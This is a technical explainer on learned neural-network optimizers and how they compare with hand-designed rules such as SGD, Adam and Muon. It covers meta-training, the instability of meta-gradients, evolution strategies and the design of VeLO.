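# Learned optimizers against hand-designed optimizers in large-scale neural network training

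## What an optimizer does and how one can be learned

An optimizer is the rule that changes a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, during training. People designed the commonly used optimizers by hand, including stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and Muon, and each is a few lines of algebra with a few settings to tune. A learned optimizer replaces the algebra with a second, much smaller neural network. Researchers train this small network by having it train many practice models and adjusting it until those models perform better.

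Researchers have worked on the idea since 2016. Part of its appeal is that, in many domains, features that networks learn from data have already replaced features that people designed. Yet the networks themselves were still trained with hand-designed rules, as Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *VeLO*, a paper on the learned optimizer of that name. A learned optimizer could also save money, since a rule that reached the same quality in half the steps could nearly halve the cost of a large training run. And because a learned optimizer is a small AI system that trains other AI systems, it comes up when people ask how far AI could speed up its own development.

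### Loss, gradient, step

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. In a training step, the computer runs a batch through the network, computes the loss and gradient, and updates every weight according to the optimizer's rule. A batch is a small random sample of the data, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset.

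SGD is the simplest rule:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

Here w is a weight, g its gradient, t the step number and η the learning rate, which sets how far the weight moves. The minus sign moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 moves to 0.3. A learning rate that is too high makes the weights overshoot, sometimes until the loss diverges, and one that is too low makes training take more steps than it needs.

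Practitioners therefore vary the learning rate during training according to a learning-rate schedule. In one common schedule, described in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), the learning rate rises linearly to a peak, stays there until 80% of the steps are done, and then falls linearly to zero. This decrease matters a good deal because small steps late in training let the weights settle, whereas large ones would keep them bouncing around in the noise.

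Momentum adds a memory to SGD:

mₜ = μ mₜ₋₁ + gₜ

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η mₜ

With μ = 0.95, momentum builds up to twenty times the size of a constant gradient, but only to about half the size of one that flips sign at every step. The weights therefore move faster in directions where successive batches give similar gradients.

### Adam and AdamW

Under SGD the size of a move is proportional to the gradient, and gradients can differ by orders of magnitude between parts of a network. No single learning rate suits them all. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, dealt with this by keeping two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

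mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Their default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero. Take two weights at the very first step, one with a gradient of 0.01 and the other with a gradient of 10:

| First step | Gradient 0.01 | Gradient 10 |
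|---|---|---|
| m₁ = 0.1 × g | 0.001 | 1 |
| v₁ = 0.001 × g² | 0.0000001 | 0.1 |
| m̂₁ = m₁ / 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| v̂₁ = v₁ / 0.001 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| m̂₁ / √v̂₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Size of Adam's move | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Size of SGD's move at the same η | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

The gradients differ by a factor of a thousand, but the updates agree to about one part in a million because any factor that multiplies the gradient appears in both m̂ and √v̂ and cancels. The remaining difference comes from ε.

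The third line of the rule, the bias correction, is needed because the averages start at zero and would otherwise be too small in early steps. Without it, the first ratio would be 0.1 / √0.001, or about 3.2, so the first step would be about three times too large. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) shows that, for a constant gradient, the corrected averages equal the gradient and its square from the first step, whereas the uncorrected average of squares takes on the order of a thousand steps to approach the true value.

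Later moves vary in size. Suppose the weight with gradient 0.01 gets a gradient of −0.01 at the second step. Then m̂ falls almost to zero while v̂ stays the same, and the move shrinks to about 0.00005, a nineteenth of the first. Kingma and Ba loosely describe the ratio m̂ / √v̂ as a signal-to-noise ratio. It is small when successive gradients have opposite signs, so Adam takes small steps. Setting β₁ and β₂ to zero turns off the averaging, and each move then depends only on the sign of the gradient. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) bases its account of Adam on this connection.

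AdamW, long the standard choice for large language models, adds one term:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) − η λ wₜ

The last term, weight decay, shrinks every weight at each step by a small fraction equal to the learning rate times λ, which keeps weights from growing without limit. It is called "decoupled" because it is not included in the averages m and v.

### Muon

Adam treats each weight separately, but most weights of a network sit in matrices. A layer multiplies its list of inputs by a weight matrix W to get its list of outputs, so the update to W is also a matrix. The singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ, splits any matrix M into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, each with a strength called its singular value, which Σ holds. If a few of the update's singular values are much larger than the others, the update changes the layer strongly along a few directions and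 hardly at all along the rest.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators released in 2024, evens them out. *NorMuon* (2025), a paper on a later variant, gives the rule in three lines:

Mₜ = μ Mₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Oₜ = NS5(Mₜ)

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η Oₜ

The first line is ordinary momentum, with the gradient G in matrix form. The second approximately replaces every singular value with 1 and leaves the directions unchanged, so O is close to UVᵀ. Bernstein and Newhouse prove that UVᵀ is the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix to M, where semi-orthogonal means that the rows (or columns) are perpendicular to each other and have length one. They also show that Shampoo, an older hand-designed optimizer that rescales each gradient matrix from both sides using accumulated statistics, yields the same UVᵀ without the accumulation.

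Computing the decomposition exactly at every step would cost too much. Muon uses a Newton-Schulz iteration instead, which needs nothing but matrix multiplication. It starts from X = M divided by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750, c = 2.0315

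Each round maps a singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. Over five rounds, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. It never settles at 1, so the updates are only nearly orthogonal. *Accelerating Newton-Schulz Iteration for Orthogonalization via Chebyshev-type Polynomials* (2025) reports that the resulting singular values fall between 0.7 and 1.2. Bernstein and Newhouse's simpler version, s → 1.5s − 0.5s³, does converge to 1, but five rounds bring 0.1 up to only 0.66. Jordan's coefficients sacrifice accuracy to increase small singular values faster.

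Orthogonalizing does not help with vectors, such as lists of biases or scaling factors. A vector is a matrix with one column, so it has a single singular value, and orthogonalizing would only rescale it to length one. In the method's code repository, *Muon optimizer*, Jordan therefore instructs users to apply Muon only to internal weights with two or more dimensions, and to use AdamW for scalars, vectors, embeddings and the final classifier layer. The embedding table, which turns each word into a list of numbers, is a matrix, but each input selects only one row. Bernstein and Newhouse argue that such a layer calls for a different measure of size from a layer that mixes all its inputs. The reason for excluding the final layer is based more on experience than theory.

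Running two rules side by side raises a matter of scale. A full-rank semi-orthogonal matrix of shape A × B has a typical entry of size 1/√max(A, B), so wide layers would move less than narrow ones. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, corrected for this and matched Muon's moves to the usual size of AdamW's:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η (0.2 √max(A, B) Oₜ + λ Wₜ)

With that change, both rules can share one learning rate and one weight decay. Researchers still disagree about why evening out the singular values should help. The usual explanation is that it keeps a few dominant directions from crowding out the others, but Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) contend in *Muon is Not That Special* that random or even inverted singular values work just as well.

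### From a fixed rule to a learned one

All of these rules subtract something from the old weight, and they differ in how they compute it. Write that something as U. For SGD, U = ηg, a function with one setting. A learned optimizer keeps the frame and makes U a neural network:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − U(gₜ, …; θ)

Here θ stands for the small network's own weights, its meta-parameters. The dots stand for any inputs besides the gradient, such as Adam's two running averages, the current value of the weight, the current loss, and the fraction of the run already completed. The network may also carry a memory from step to step. Since a small network with Adam's averages as inputs can approximate Adam's ratio, the possible learned rules include good approximations to the familiar ones, along with a vast number that nobody has written down. To get a useful rule, someone has to find good values for θ.

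Designers usually apply the same small network, with the same θ, to every weight of the model. Weights in different layers still get different updates because their gradients and averages differ. Sharing θ lets an optimizer learned on a practice model with ten thousand weights run on a model with a billion, which would be impossible if θ had separate entries for each weight. The network has to be tiny because it runs once per weight at each step. In VeLO, the network that runs on each weight has hidden layers of four units, and a larger network that runs once per weight matrix supplies its θ.

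Some learned optimizers decide the direction and size of each step as well as the schedule. Others are partly hand-designed, such as *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), which leaves the learning rate and its schedule to the user. Its network proposes an update, the optimizer applies a Newton-Schulz iteration and rescales the result, and then it applies the user's learning rate and decoupled weight decay.

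### Training the optimizer

The search for θ puts one training process inside another. Inner training is the ordinary training of a practice model, with the learned optimizer doing the updates. Meta-training is the outer process, and it goes round like this:

1. Pick a practice task, for instance a small image classifier with its dataset, and give the classifier fresh random weights.
2. Train it for N steps with U(g, …; θ). N is the unroll length.
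3. Score the run with a number L(θ), the meta-loss.
4. Estimate how L would change with θ, and adjust θ to lower it.

The cycle then repeats with a new task. One update to an ordinary network takes one batch of data, but one update to θ can take an entire training run, or thousands of runs when the makers average over many tasks. Step 4 is also the technically hard one, because a small change in θ at the start of a long run can alter everything after it. Once meta-training ends, θ usually stays fixed, and users apply the optimizer to their own models.

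Meta-training on a single task would produce an excellent optimizer for that task, but it would take far more compute than training the model directly. The extra compute is worthwhile only if the optimizer is reused many times, so researchers meta-train on a collection of tasks and hope the optimizer also works on new ones.

The two common meta-objectives for scoring a run in step 3 are the average loss over all N steps and the final loss, at step N alone. They can rank runs differently. Suppose run A has losses of 4, 3, 3 and 3 over four steps, and run B has 8, 7, 5 and 1. Run A has the lower average loss (3.25 against 5.25), but run B has the lower final loss (1 against 3). Average loss rewards fast early progress. It also gives a usable signal from any stretch of the run, which lets Moudgil and colleagues adjust θ every 50 inner steps without waiting for the end. Metz and colleagues chose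 final loss because it is closer to what a user wants. They ran every practice run to completion and accepted that the resulting optimizer may let the loss plateau, or even rise, partway through. The final loss can also be measured on held-out data, which rewards models that do well on examples they did not train on.

### Beyond the practice tasks

Practice tasks have to be small because meta-training runs so many of them. But nobody needs a learned optimizer for small tasks, so its value depends on meta-generalization, which is how well it works on training runs unlike the practice tasks. A training run can differ from the practice tasks in three ways.

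- Larger models. A rule tuned on thousands of weights may produce moves of the wrong size when it meets a billion.
- Longer runs. After 2,000 practice steps, a run of 50,000 brings the network averages and loss levels that it never met in meta-training, and small errors have more time to add up.
- New kinds of task. A rule that practised on image classifiers may have to train a language model, or an agent in reinforcement learning, where the gradients are noisier and the objective shifts as the agent's behaviour changes.

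A test on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, an optimizer may train a large model well for a few thousand steps and still fail on a long run.

### What a fair win requires

One way to compare two optimizers is to train the same model with each and see which loss is lower, but the result depends heavily on how much effort the experimenter put into each.

A fair comparison gives each optimizer the same tuning budget, the number of trial runs allowed for choosing its settings, because good settings for one optimizer do not carry over to another. For example, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposed that Muon's weight decay should fall with the square of the scheduled learning rate rather than in proportion to it. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, compared the two versions of Muon on small language models. When both used the same setting, the new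 version appeared to reduce computation by a factor of 1.52, but after Xin tuned both, the factor was 1.03.

The tuning budget is harder to define for learned optimizers, because some have no settings to tune. Metz and colleagues compared theirs with other optimizers given 15 learning-rate trials, spaced at half powers of ten, and with one given 1,000 trials over many settings. A user who can run 1,000 trials and a user who can run only one will reasonably want different answers, so every claimed speedup should come with its tuning budget.

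Comparisons of optimizers need to report both steps and clock time, because a more elaborate update rule takes longer per step. An optimizer that needs 30% fewer steps but takes 1.5 times as long per step finishes 5% later. This also applies to Muon, because the Newton-Schulz iteration accounts for most of its computation. *DMuon* (2026) notes that this computation grows quickly with the size of the matrices. Metz and colleagues concede that learned optimizers have the same problem, since a user could spend the time saved by a simpler rule on more steps or more careful tuning.

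Training loss is not enough either. Once a model begins to memorize its training examples, its validation loss, measured on data held back from training, can get worse while training loss improves. An optimizer meta-trained only to lower training loss might be very good at making models memorize.

Optimizers should be compared at the end of a training run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* warns that the ranking of two optimizers can change as the learning rate decays, so the one ahead at the halfway mark may not be ahead at the end. It also recommends tests at several model sizes, which is directly relevant to learned optimizers that were trained on tiny models.

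A learned optimizer should be compared with the strongest hand-designed optimizer available. Metz and colleagues used their 1,000 trials to tune NAdamW, a variant of AdamW that includes many popular optimizers as special cases and is much harder to beat than Adam with a tuned learning rate. For a learned optimizer meant for today's large language models, AdamW alone is no longer enough, so the comparison should also include a well-tuned Muon.

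## Early experiments and why long runs are hard to learn from

The line of work that led to VeLO began with practice runs of only 100 steps. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced the update rule with an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Each weight of the practice model had its own memory, but all of them shared a single θ. The LSTM had two layers of 20 units, and its only input was the weight's gradient, so it had to learn anything resembling momentum during meta-training.

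The learned optimizer, an LSTM, trained mainly on a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, which had one hidden layer of 20 units and about 16,000 weights. It was compared with SGD, Nesterov momentum, Adam, and RMSprop, which is roughly Adam without the averaged gradient. Each of these had a learning rate tuned for the task and default values for everything else. The LSTM beat all four by a wide margin over 100 steps and was still ahead at 200. It also beat them when the classifier had 40 hidden units or a second hidden layer.

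Then the researchers replaced the classifier's sigmoid units, which squash their input into the range from 0 to 1, with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. The LSTM could no longer train the model properly. The researchers got good results on a classifier of small colour photographs only after they meta-trained two LSTMs, one for the convolutional layers (which slide small filters over the image) and one for the fully connected layers.

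Lv, Jiang and Li (2017), in *Learning Gradient Descent*, rebuilt this optimizer and measured how it did outside its practice conditions. Even on its own practice task, the loss stopped falling after about 400 steps and then rose steeply. They also varied the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, and compared the final loss with that of tuned Adam and of their own design, RNNprop:

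| Activation in the digit classifier | 2016 LSTM optimizer | Adam | RNNprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (used in meta-training) | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| ReLU | 1.05 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| ELU | 13.51 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Tanh | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

RNNprop is also an LSTM, but its inputs are Adam's ratio m̂ / √v̂ and g / √v̂, where g is the raw gradient, so the overall size of the gradients cancels as it does in Adam. During meta-training, Lv and colleagues also rescaled every weight of the practice model by a random factor between about 0.05 and 20. An optimizer that had only memorized the right step size for one model would do badly with this rescaling. Their control experiments suggest that the rescaling helped more than any other change.

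RNNprop, trained on 100-step runs, kept up with tuned hand-designed optimizers for 2,000 steps. At 10,000 steps its loss was still falling, but the tuned optimizers had overtaken it. Lv and colleagues point out in its defense that Adam beat RNNprop only when Adam's learning rate was between 0.004 and 0.01. That is an advantage for someone who cannot do any tuning, though a handful of trials would find such an interval. On two of the three convolutional networks they also tested, the best hand-designed optimizer beat RNNprop. They acknowledge that RNNprop lost on some tasks, particularly much longer runs and different datasets.

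### Larger models and more practice tasks

In *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce the learned optimizer's computational overhead and make it less specialized. Their optimizer had three tiers: a recurrent network of 10 units for each weight, one of 20 units for each weight matrix, and one of 20 units for the whole model. The upper tiers pool information from many weights and pass it down, so the network that runs on each weight can stay small.

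The practice tasks were two-dimensional test functions from the optimization literature, quadratic bowls, logistic regression, and versions of these with noise or with most gradients set to zero. None included a neural network. Run lengths varied at random, averaging roughly 50 segments of 250 steps. The meta-loss was the average logarithm of the loss, so a drop from 0.01 to 0.001 counted as much as a drop from 1 to 0.1.

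On small image classifiers, the learned optimizer matched Adam, RMSprop and SGD with momentum, even though it had never been trained on a neural network. The team then tried it on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, with two full-sized models of the time, Inception V3 and ResNet V2. For the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, it kept pace with optimizers that other researchers had tuned for those models. Then it stopped making progress, and the loss on Inception V3 settled at about 6.5. Guessing evenly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of ln 1000, or about 6.9, so if 6.5 is the plain classification loss, the model had learned very little.

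The optimizer stalled even though its practice runs had many steps. Wichrowska and colleagues observed that it often solved the small practice problems almost exactly early in the run, so the remaining steps taught it little. They tried to keep the later steps informative by adding noise to the practice weights. The optimizer in the Inception run already had this improvement. It was also slower than Adam and RMSprop in wall-clock time when batches were small.

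A year later, *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) narrowed meta-training to one kind of model, a three-layer convolutional network with 20,000 weights, on ten-class problems drawn from ImageNet. The optimizer was a plain network with one hidden layer of 32 units. It received the gradient, the weight, momentum averages over several timescales and the step number. The practice runs grew to 10,000 steps.

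They also chose a demanding rival. Besides Adam, RMSprop and momentum with 11 learning rates each, they tuned eight settings of Adam, including its schedule and regularization, over more than 2,000 combinations. The learned optimizer beat this version of Adam on most of 100 tasks with image classes that it had not met in meta-training. It also won on clock time, despite running only 177 batches per second on a GPU against Adam's 278. At those speeds it had to reach the same loss in fewer than 64% of Adam's steps to come out ahead. (The team calculated clock time from these speeds because their logging would have distorted a direct measurement.)

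This was probably the first learned optimizer to beat hand-designed ones in wall-clock time, but it did so on a tiny model of the same kind it was meta-trained on. When the team added batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales activations, to the model and meta-trained again, the new optimizer beat Adam with a tuned learning rate but not Adam with eight tuned settings.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) came closest to a general-purpose optimizer in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*. They meta-trained an optimizer on about 6,000 tasks, including language models, image classifiers and simple test functions, each taking at most 100 milliseconds per training step. The optimizer combined a small network for each weight with an LSTM for each weight matrix. It also received the validation loss, so it could react when the model it was training began to overfit.

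On unseen tasks from the same collection, the learned optimizer without tuning did better on average than any rival that used one setting for every task. It also did better than Adam with 14 learning-rate trials per task. It had no advantage over rivals with larger tuning budgets, and the team describes it as comparable to hand-designed rules after a modest hyperparameter search.

The results were weaker on tasks less like those in the collection. On fully connected networks for small photographs, training diverged when the model's settings were too far from those in meta-training. On a 35-layer ResNet for ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the learned optimizer did slightly worse than Adam and momentum. Those two had tuned learning rates but no schedules, and a stronger baseline would have widened the gap.

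### The meta-gradient as a product

Most of these teams had trouble with the meta-gradient, which measures how the loss of the practice run would change with θ. They needed it to improve θ, but it becomes unreliable when the run is long.

Let sₜ stand for everything that one training step hands to the next, namely the model's weights and the optimizer's memory. A step computes sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, θ). A small change in θ alters sₜ₊₁ directly, because the rule in this step is different, and indirectly, because the earlier steps have already changed sₜ. The chain rule adds the two effects:

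dsₜ₊₁/dθ = Jₜ · dsₜ/dθ + Bₜ, where Jₜ = ∂F/∂sₜ and Bₜ = ∂F/∂θ

The starting state does not depend on θ, so ds₀/dθ = 0. Applying the formula N times gives:

ds_N/dθ = B_N₋₁ + J_N₋₁ B_N₋₂ + J_N₋₁ J_N₋₂ B_N₋₃ + … + (J_N₋₁ ⋯ J₁) B₀

Multiplying this sum by the gradient of the final loss gives the meta-gradient. The influence of the first step is multiplied by N − 1 factors. Early terms therefore grow exponentially with the length of the run if the factors tend to enlarge what they multiply, and vanish if the factors tend to shrink it.

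The simplest case is plain gradient descent with the learning rate, here α, as the only meta-parameter. Then J = 1 − αH, where H is the curvature (the second derivative of the loss), and B is minus the gradient. Take the loss f = x²/2, which has gradient x and curvature 1. Each step multiplies x by 1 − α, so after i steps x equals (1 − α)ⁱ x₀. In a run of 100 steps, the term from step i contains i factors of 1 − α from the gradient and 99 − i from the later steps. Every one of the 100 terms therefore equals −(1 − α)⁹⁹ x₀, and the sum is:

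dx₁₀₀/dα = −100 (1 − α)⁹⁹ x₀

| Learning rate α | Multiplier per step | Final x, as a multiple of x₀ | Derivative of final x, as a multiple of x₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | −1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.000027 | 0.003 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 13,781 | 1,250,000 |

Moving α from 1.9 to 2.1 multiplies the derivative by more than 400 million, so an update rule for θ that takes sensible steps at one of these values will do nothing or something absurd at the other. At α = 0.5, the derivative is practically zero because the run converged long before step 100, so the final loss contains no usable information about α. The average loss still has a usable derivative with respect to α there, about −0.009 x₀². Nearly all of it comes from the first few steps, and its sign correctly indicates that a higher learning rate is better.

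A real network has many directions with different curvatures, and the curvatures change during training. If the factors stay above 1 in size for a while in even one direction, the whole sum explodes. Long runs also make the meta-loss rugged. In their 2018 paper, Metz and colleagues illustrate this with the loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has a valley at w = 0 and a deeper one near 3.5. Starting from w = −1.2, gradient descent with low momentum settles in the first valley, while somewhat higher momentum carries it into the second. With still more momentum, it swings between the two before settling. As the number of steps grows, the final loss therefore becomes an almost discontinuous function of the momentum.

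They found similar behaviour in a small neural network, which they trained with Adam for 40 steps at 100 different learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness fixed. The runs stayed together at first, then drifted apart and ended with very different weights, although the learning rates differed by only 1%. Even an exact derivative is of little use on such a surface, because the slope it gives holds only over a tiny distance.

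### Truncation

The obvious remedy is to cut the run into short segments and differentiate through one segment at a time, treating its starting state as fixed. This multiplies fewer factors together, requires storing fewer intermediate states, and yields an update to θ after each segment. Andrychowicz and colleagues used segments of 20 steps. They also ignored the effect of θ on the practice model's later gradients, so they didn't have to compute second derivatives.

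Meta-training on short runs biases a learned optimizer toward short-term gains. For example, the loss (10x² + y²)/2 is steep in x and shallow in y, and equals 5.5 at x = y = 1. If gradient descent starts there and runs for one step, the best learning rate is about 0.101. It removes almost all of the loss from x and leaves a total of 0.40, whereas a rate of 0.182 overshoots in x and leaves 3.7. After 50 steps, however, the rate of 0.182 has reduced the loss to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, some 900 times lower than the rate of 0.101, because it makes faster progress along y. Meta-training on one-step runs would still select the lower rate.

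The 2018 experiments by Metz and colleagues show the same thing in a neural network. They meta-learned Adam's learning rate for a small digit classifier, starting from 0.001, which was close to the best value. With short segments, the learning rate fell and the loss got worse. The sum of the truncated meta-gradients tended to point in the opposite direction from the true one. Segments of 1,000 steps or more did much better, but long segments make the meta-gradients explode again. As a compromise, the team gradually lengthened the segments from 50 steps to 10,000 and changed how they estimated the meta-gradient.

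### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid the product of derivatives by not differentiating through the run at all. The method replaces the rugged meta-loss L with a smoothed version, its average over small random changes to θ:

L_smooth(θ) = average of L(θ + σn), where n is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution

Here σ sets the size of the changes. To estimate the slope of L_smooth, the researchers draw n, carry out one practice run with θ + σn and another with θ − σn, and compute:

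g = n · (L(θ + σn) − L(θ − σn)) / 2σ

Suppose θ is only the momentum setting, now at 0.68, the final loss drops from 0 to −3.1 once momentum passes 0.70, and σ = 0.05. With n = 1, the two runs use momentum of 0.73 and 0.63 and end with losses of −3.1 and 0. The estimate is −3.1 / 0.1 = −31, so a descent step would correctly raise the momentum. The ordinary derivative at 0.68 would be close to zero because the loss is flat there.

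Averaged over many draws, g equals the slope of the smoothed loss, and it cannot explode unless the losses do. However, each pair of runs tests only one random direction among all the meta-parameters, so a single estimate is very noisy. In 2018, Metz and colleagues combined this estimate with a second one, obtained by ordinary differentiation at the randomly changed θ, and gave more weight to whichever had the lower variance. Early in meta-training, the variance from differentiation was about five orders of magnitude lower than that from evolution strategies, but later it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher. Without the combination, meta-training was less stable and produced worse optimizers.

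Evolution strategies solve the problem of exploding gradients but don't remove the bias of short segments. Removing that bias as well means carrying out every practice run to the end, so two runs of 10,000 inner steps each yield one noisy estimate and one update to θ. Segments of 50 steps would give 200 updates in the same time. In 2020, Metz and colleagues started with segments of 240 to 360 steps, with 1,024 workers computing estimates in parallel, and dealt with the bias in a second phase. VeLO was later trained on full-length runs.

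### Persistent evolution strategies

*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes in full the method used in that second phase. The method aims to get an unbiased gradient estimate from short segments. Ordinary evolution strategies on segments start both members of a pair from the same state, so comparing them misses θ's earlier effect on that state. The persistent version lets each member continue from its own state, draws a new random change to θ for every segment, and keeps a running total of the changes applied to each member.

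The derivation treats θ as if every segment had its own copy, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, all with the same value. Changing θ changes all the copies together, so the estimate multiplies the loss by the sum of the random changes. But the loss in segment t cannot depend on changes that come later, and these average out to zero. Only the changes up to segment t are needed:

g = (1/σ²) × the sum over segments of (ε₁ + … + εₜ) · Lₜ

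Here εₜ is the random change in segment t, with standard deviation σ, and Lₜ is the loss in that segment. Each term is available as soon as its segment ends, so θ can change after every segment.

A made-up run of two segments shows the difference between truncation and the persistent estimate. Let x start at 0 and grow by θ in each segment, so that x₁ = θ and x₂ = 2θ. Let the losses be L₁ = 3x₁ and L₂ = −2x₂, so that a larger x raises the loss in the first segment and lowers it in the second. The total loss is 3θ − 4θ = −θ, so the true slope is −1 and θ should rise. Truncation treats x₁ as fixed in the second segment and finds slopes of 3 and −2, which sum to +1, so θ would fall. In the persistent estimate, the first segment contributes 3 on average. The second contributes −4, because its loss responds to both ε₁ and ε₂ and the running total of perturbations includes both. The sum is −1,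 which matches the true slope.

The running total also makes the estimates noisier as the run goes on, because it grows with every segment. The method needs a meta-loss that adds up over segments, since a meta-loss equal to the final loss gives no signal until the last segment. And the estimate is strictly unbiased only if θ stays fixed during the run, whereas the point of using segments is to change θ during the run. Even so, Metz and colleagues found in 2020 that the persistent method reached a similar final performance in half the time needed when gradually lengthening the segments from 300 steps to 10,000.

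Meta-training was still delicate. The 2020 team had to cap each component of the meta-gradient at 0.1, because no learning took place without the cap. Optimizers with equal scores after the first phase could also respond quite differently to the second. The team did not know why, so it carried several candidates forward.

### What the learned rules turned out to contain

A learned optimizer that beats Adam on the tasks it was trained on may use a mechanism that people missed, or a well-tuned mixture of known techniques. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) examined the inner workings of learned optimizers to find out which. They meta-trained a recurrent network, whose only input was the gradient, on each of four small tasks: linear regression, a curved two-dimensional valley, a toy classification problem,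 and a digit classifier with 82,250 weights. On each task, the learned optimizer achieved a lower average loss than momentum, RMSprop and Adam, each tuned by random search over 2,500 settings.

Their main tool was to freeze the optimizer's memory at some moment and plot the update it would make for every possible gradient. For SGD the plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, RMSprop changes its slope, and gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens it at both ends. The same features in the plot of a learned optimizer reveal which technique it is using. By this test the networks had rediscovered three familiar ones:

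- Momentum. Near its resting state, the network's memory behaves almost linearly and decays by a fixed factor at each step, just as μ makes it do in the momentum rule. In some of the optimizers, this factor exactly matched the best hand-tuned momentum setting, and so did the performance.
- Gradient clipping. The updates level off for large gradients. How often this matters depends on the task: it rarely did in linear regression and did so more often in the curved valley.
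- Learning-rate schedules. In linear regression and digit classification, the memory drifts along a fixed path even if every gradient is zero, and the learning rate changes along the way.

The third finding may help explain why these optimizers fail on long runs. A schedule that proceeds regardless of the gradients suits the length of the practice runs, but meta-training does not teach the network what to do afterwards. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

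They did find a new way to lower the learning rate when gradients are large. Adam and RMSprop do this with a running average of squared gradients, which the learned network lacks. Instead, a series of large gradients pushes the network's memory into a region where the update changes less with the gradient, and the memory returns as the gradients shrink. The effect is much like RMSprop's, so the novelty is mostly in the mechanism.

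In the digit classifier, the learned optimizer also gave bias terms a lower learning rate than weights, and later layers a higher one than earlier layers. The researchers caution that this is only a correlation, since the optimizer may have been responding to something else that differs between layers.

All four optimizers were small and had only the gradient to work with, so a larger one with more inputs might learn more. The 2020 optimizer of Metz and colleagues showed at least one more behavior. On the loss (x − y)²/2, every point with x = y is equally good, and Adam goes to the nearest one. The learned optimizer moved along the line to the origin, as if the loss included a penalty on large weights. It probably learned this because its meta-loss was measured on validation data, which rewards anything that reduces overfitting. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*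 (2023) found that the updates of learned optimizers differ clearly from those of SGD and Adam but have similarities to those of Lion, a rule from the same year that moves each weight by a fixed amount in a direction set by the sign of a momentum average.

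## VeLO: the largest meta-training run and its makers' results

The learned optimizers of 2016 to 2020 tended to fall behind on runs much longer than their practice runs and on models unlike their practice models. With VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer", Google tried to fix both problems, largely by scale. Metz and colleagues used about a thousand times as many practice tasks as in their 2020 work and about a hundred times as much compute, some 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU-month is one of Google's AI chips running for a month). In 2022 they released the optimizer with its code and more than a million training curves.

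### A large network that sets the weights of a tiny one

The team found that small networks applied to each weight separately could beat tuned hand-designed rules on one task but lacked the capacity to do well on many. Enlarging such a network slows every training step, so VeLO keeps its per-weight network tiny and puts most of its capacity into a larger network that runs once per tensor (a block of weights, such as a layer's matrix). For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the large network runs once while the tiny one runs a million times.

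Earlier multi-tier designs, including that of Wichrowska and colleagues, passed the upper tier's results to the lower one as extra inputs. These inputs slow the lower network, which is too small to make much use of them. In VeLO, the upper network instead outputs the weights of the lower one, an arrangement known as a hypernetwork. The lower network can then apply a different rule to each tensor, and change it during the run, without getting bigger.

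Each training step with VeLO goes like this:

1. The optimizer updates its running statistics. For every weight, it keeps three averages of the gradient, with decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and an average of the squared gradient like Adam's. It also keeps three compressed versions of the squared average, and averages of the loss over ten timescales.
2. For each tensor, it reduces the statistics to a short list of numbers, such as the variance of the gradient averages. It adds numbers that describe the recent course of the loss and the fraction of the run completed.
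3. A small network processes each list. At each position in the lists, the optimizer takes the largest value across all tensors and adds it to every tensor's own list, so each tensor gets some information about the rest of the model.
4. An LSTM with 512 units, which has a separate memory for each tensor, turns the list into a step-size number c and a set of mixing numbers.
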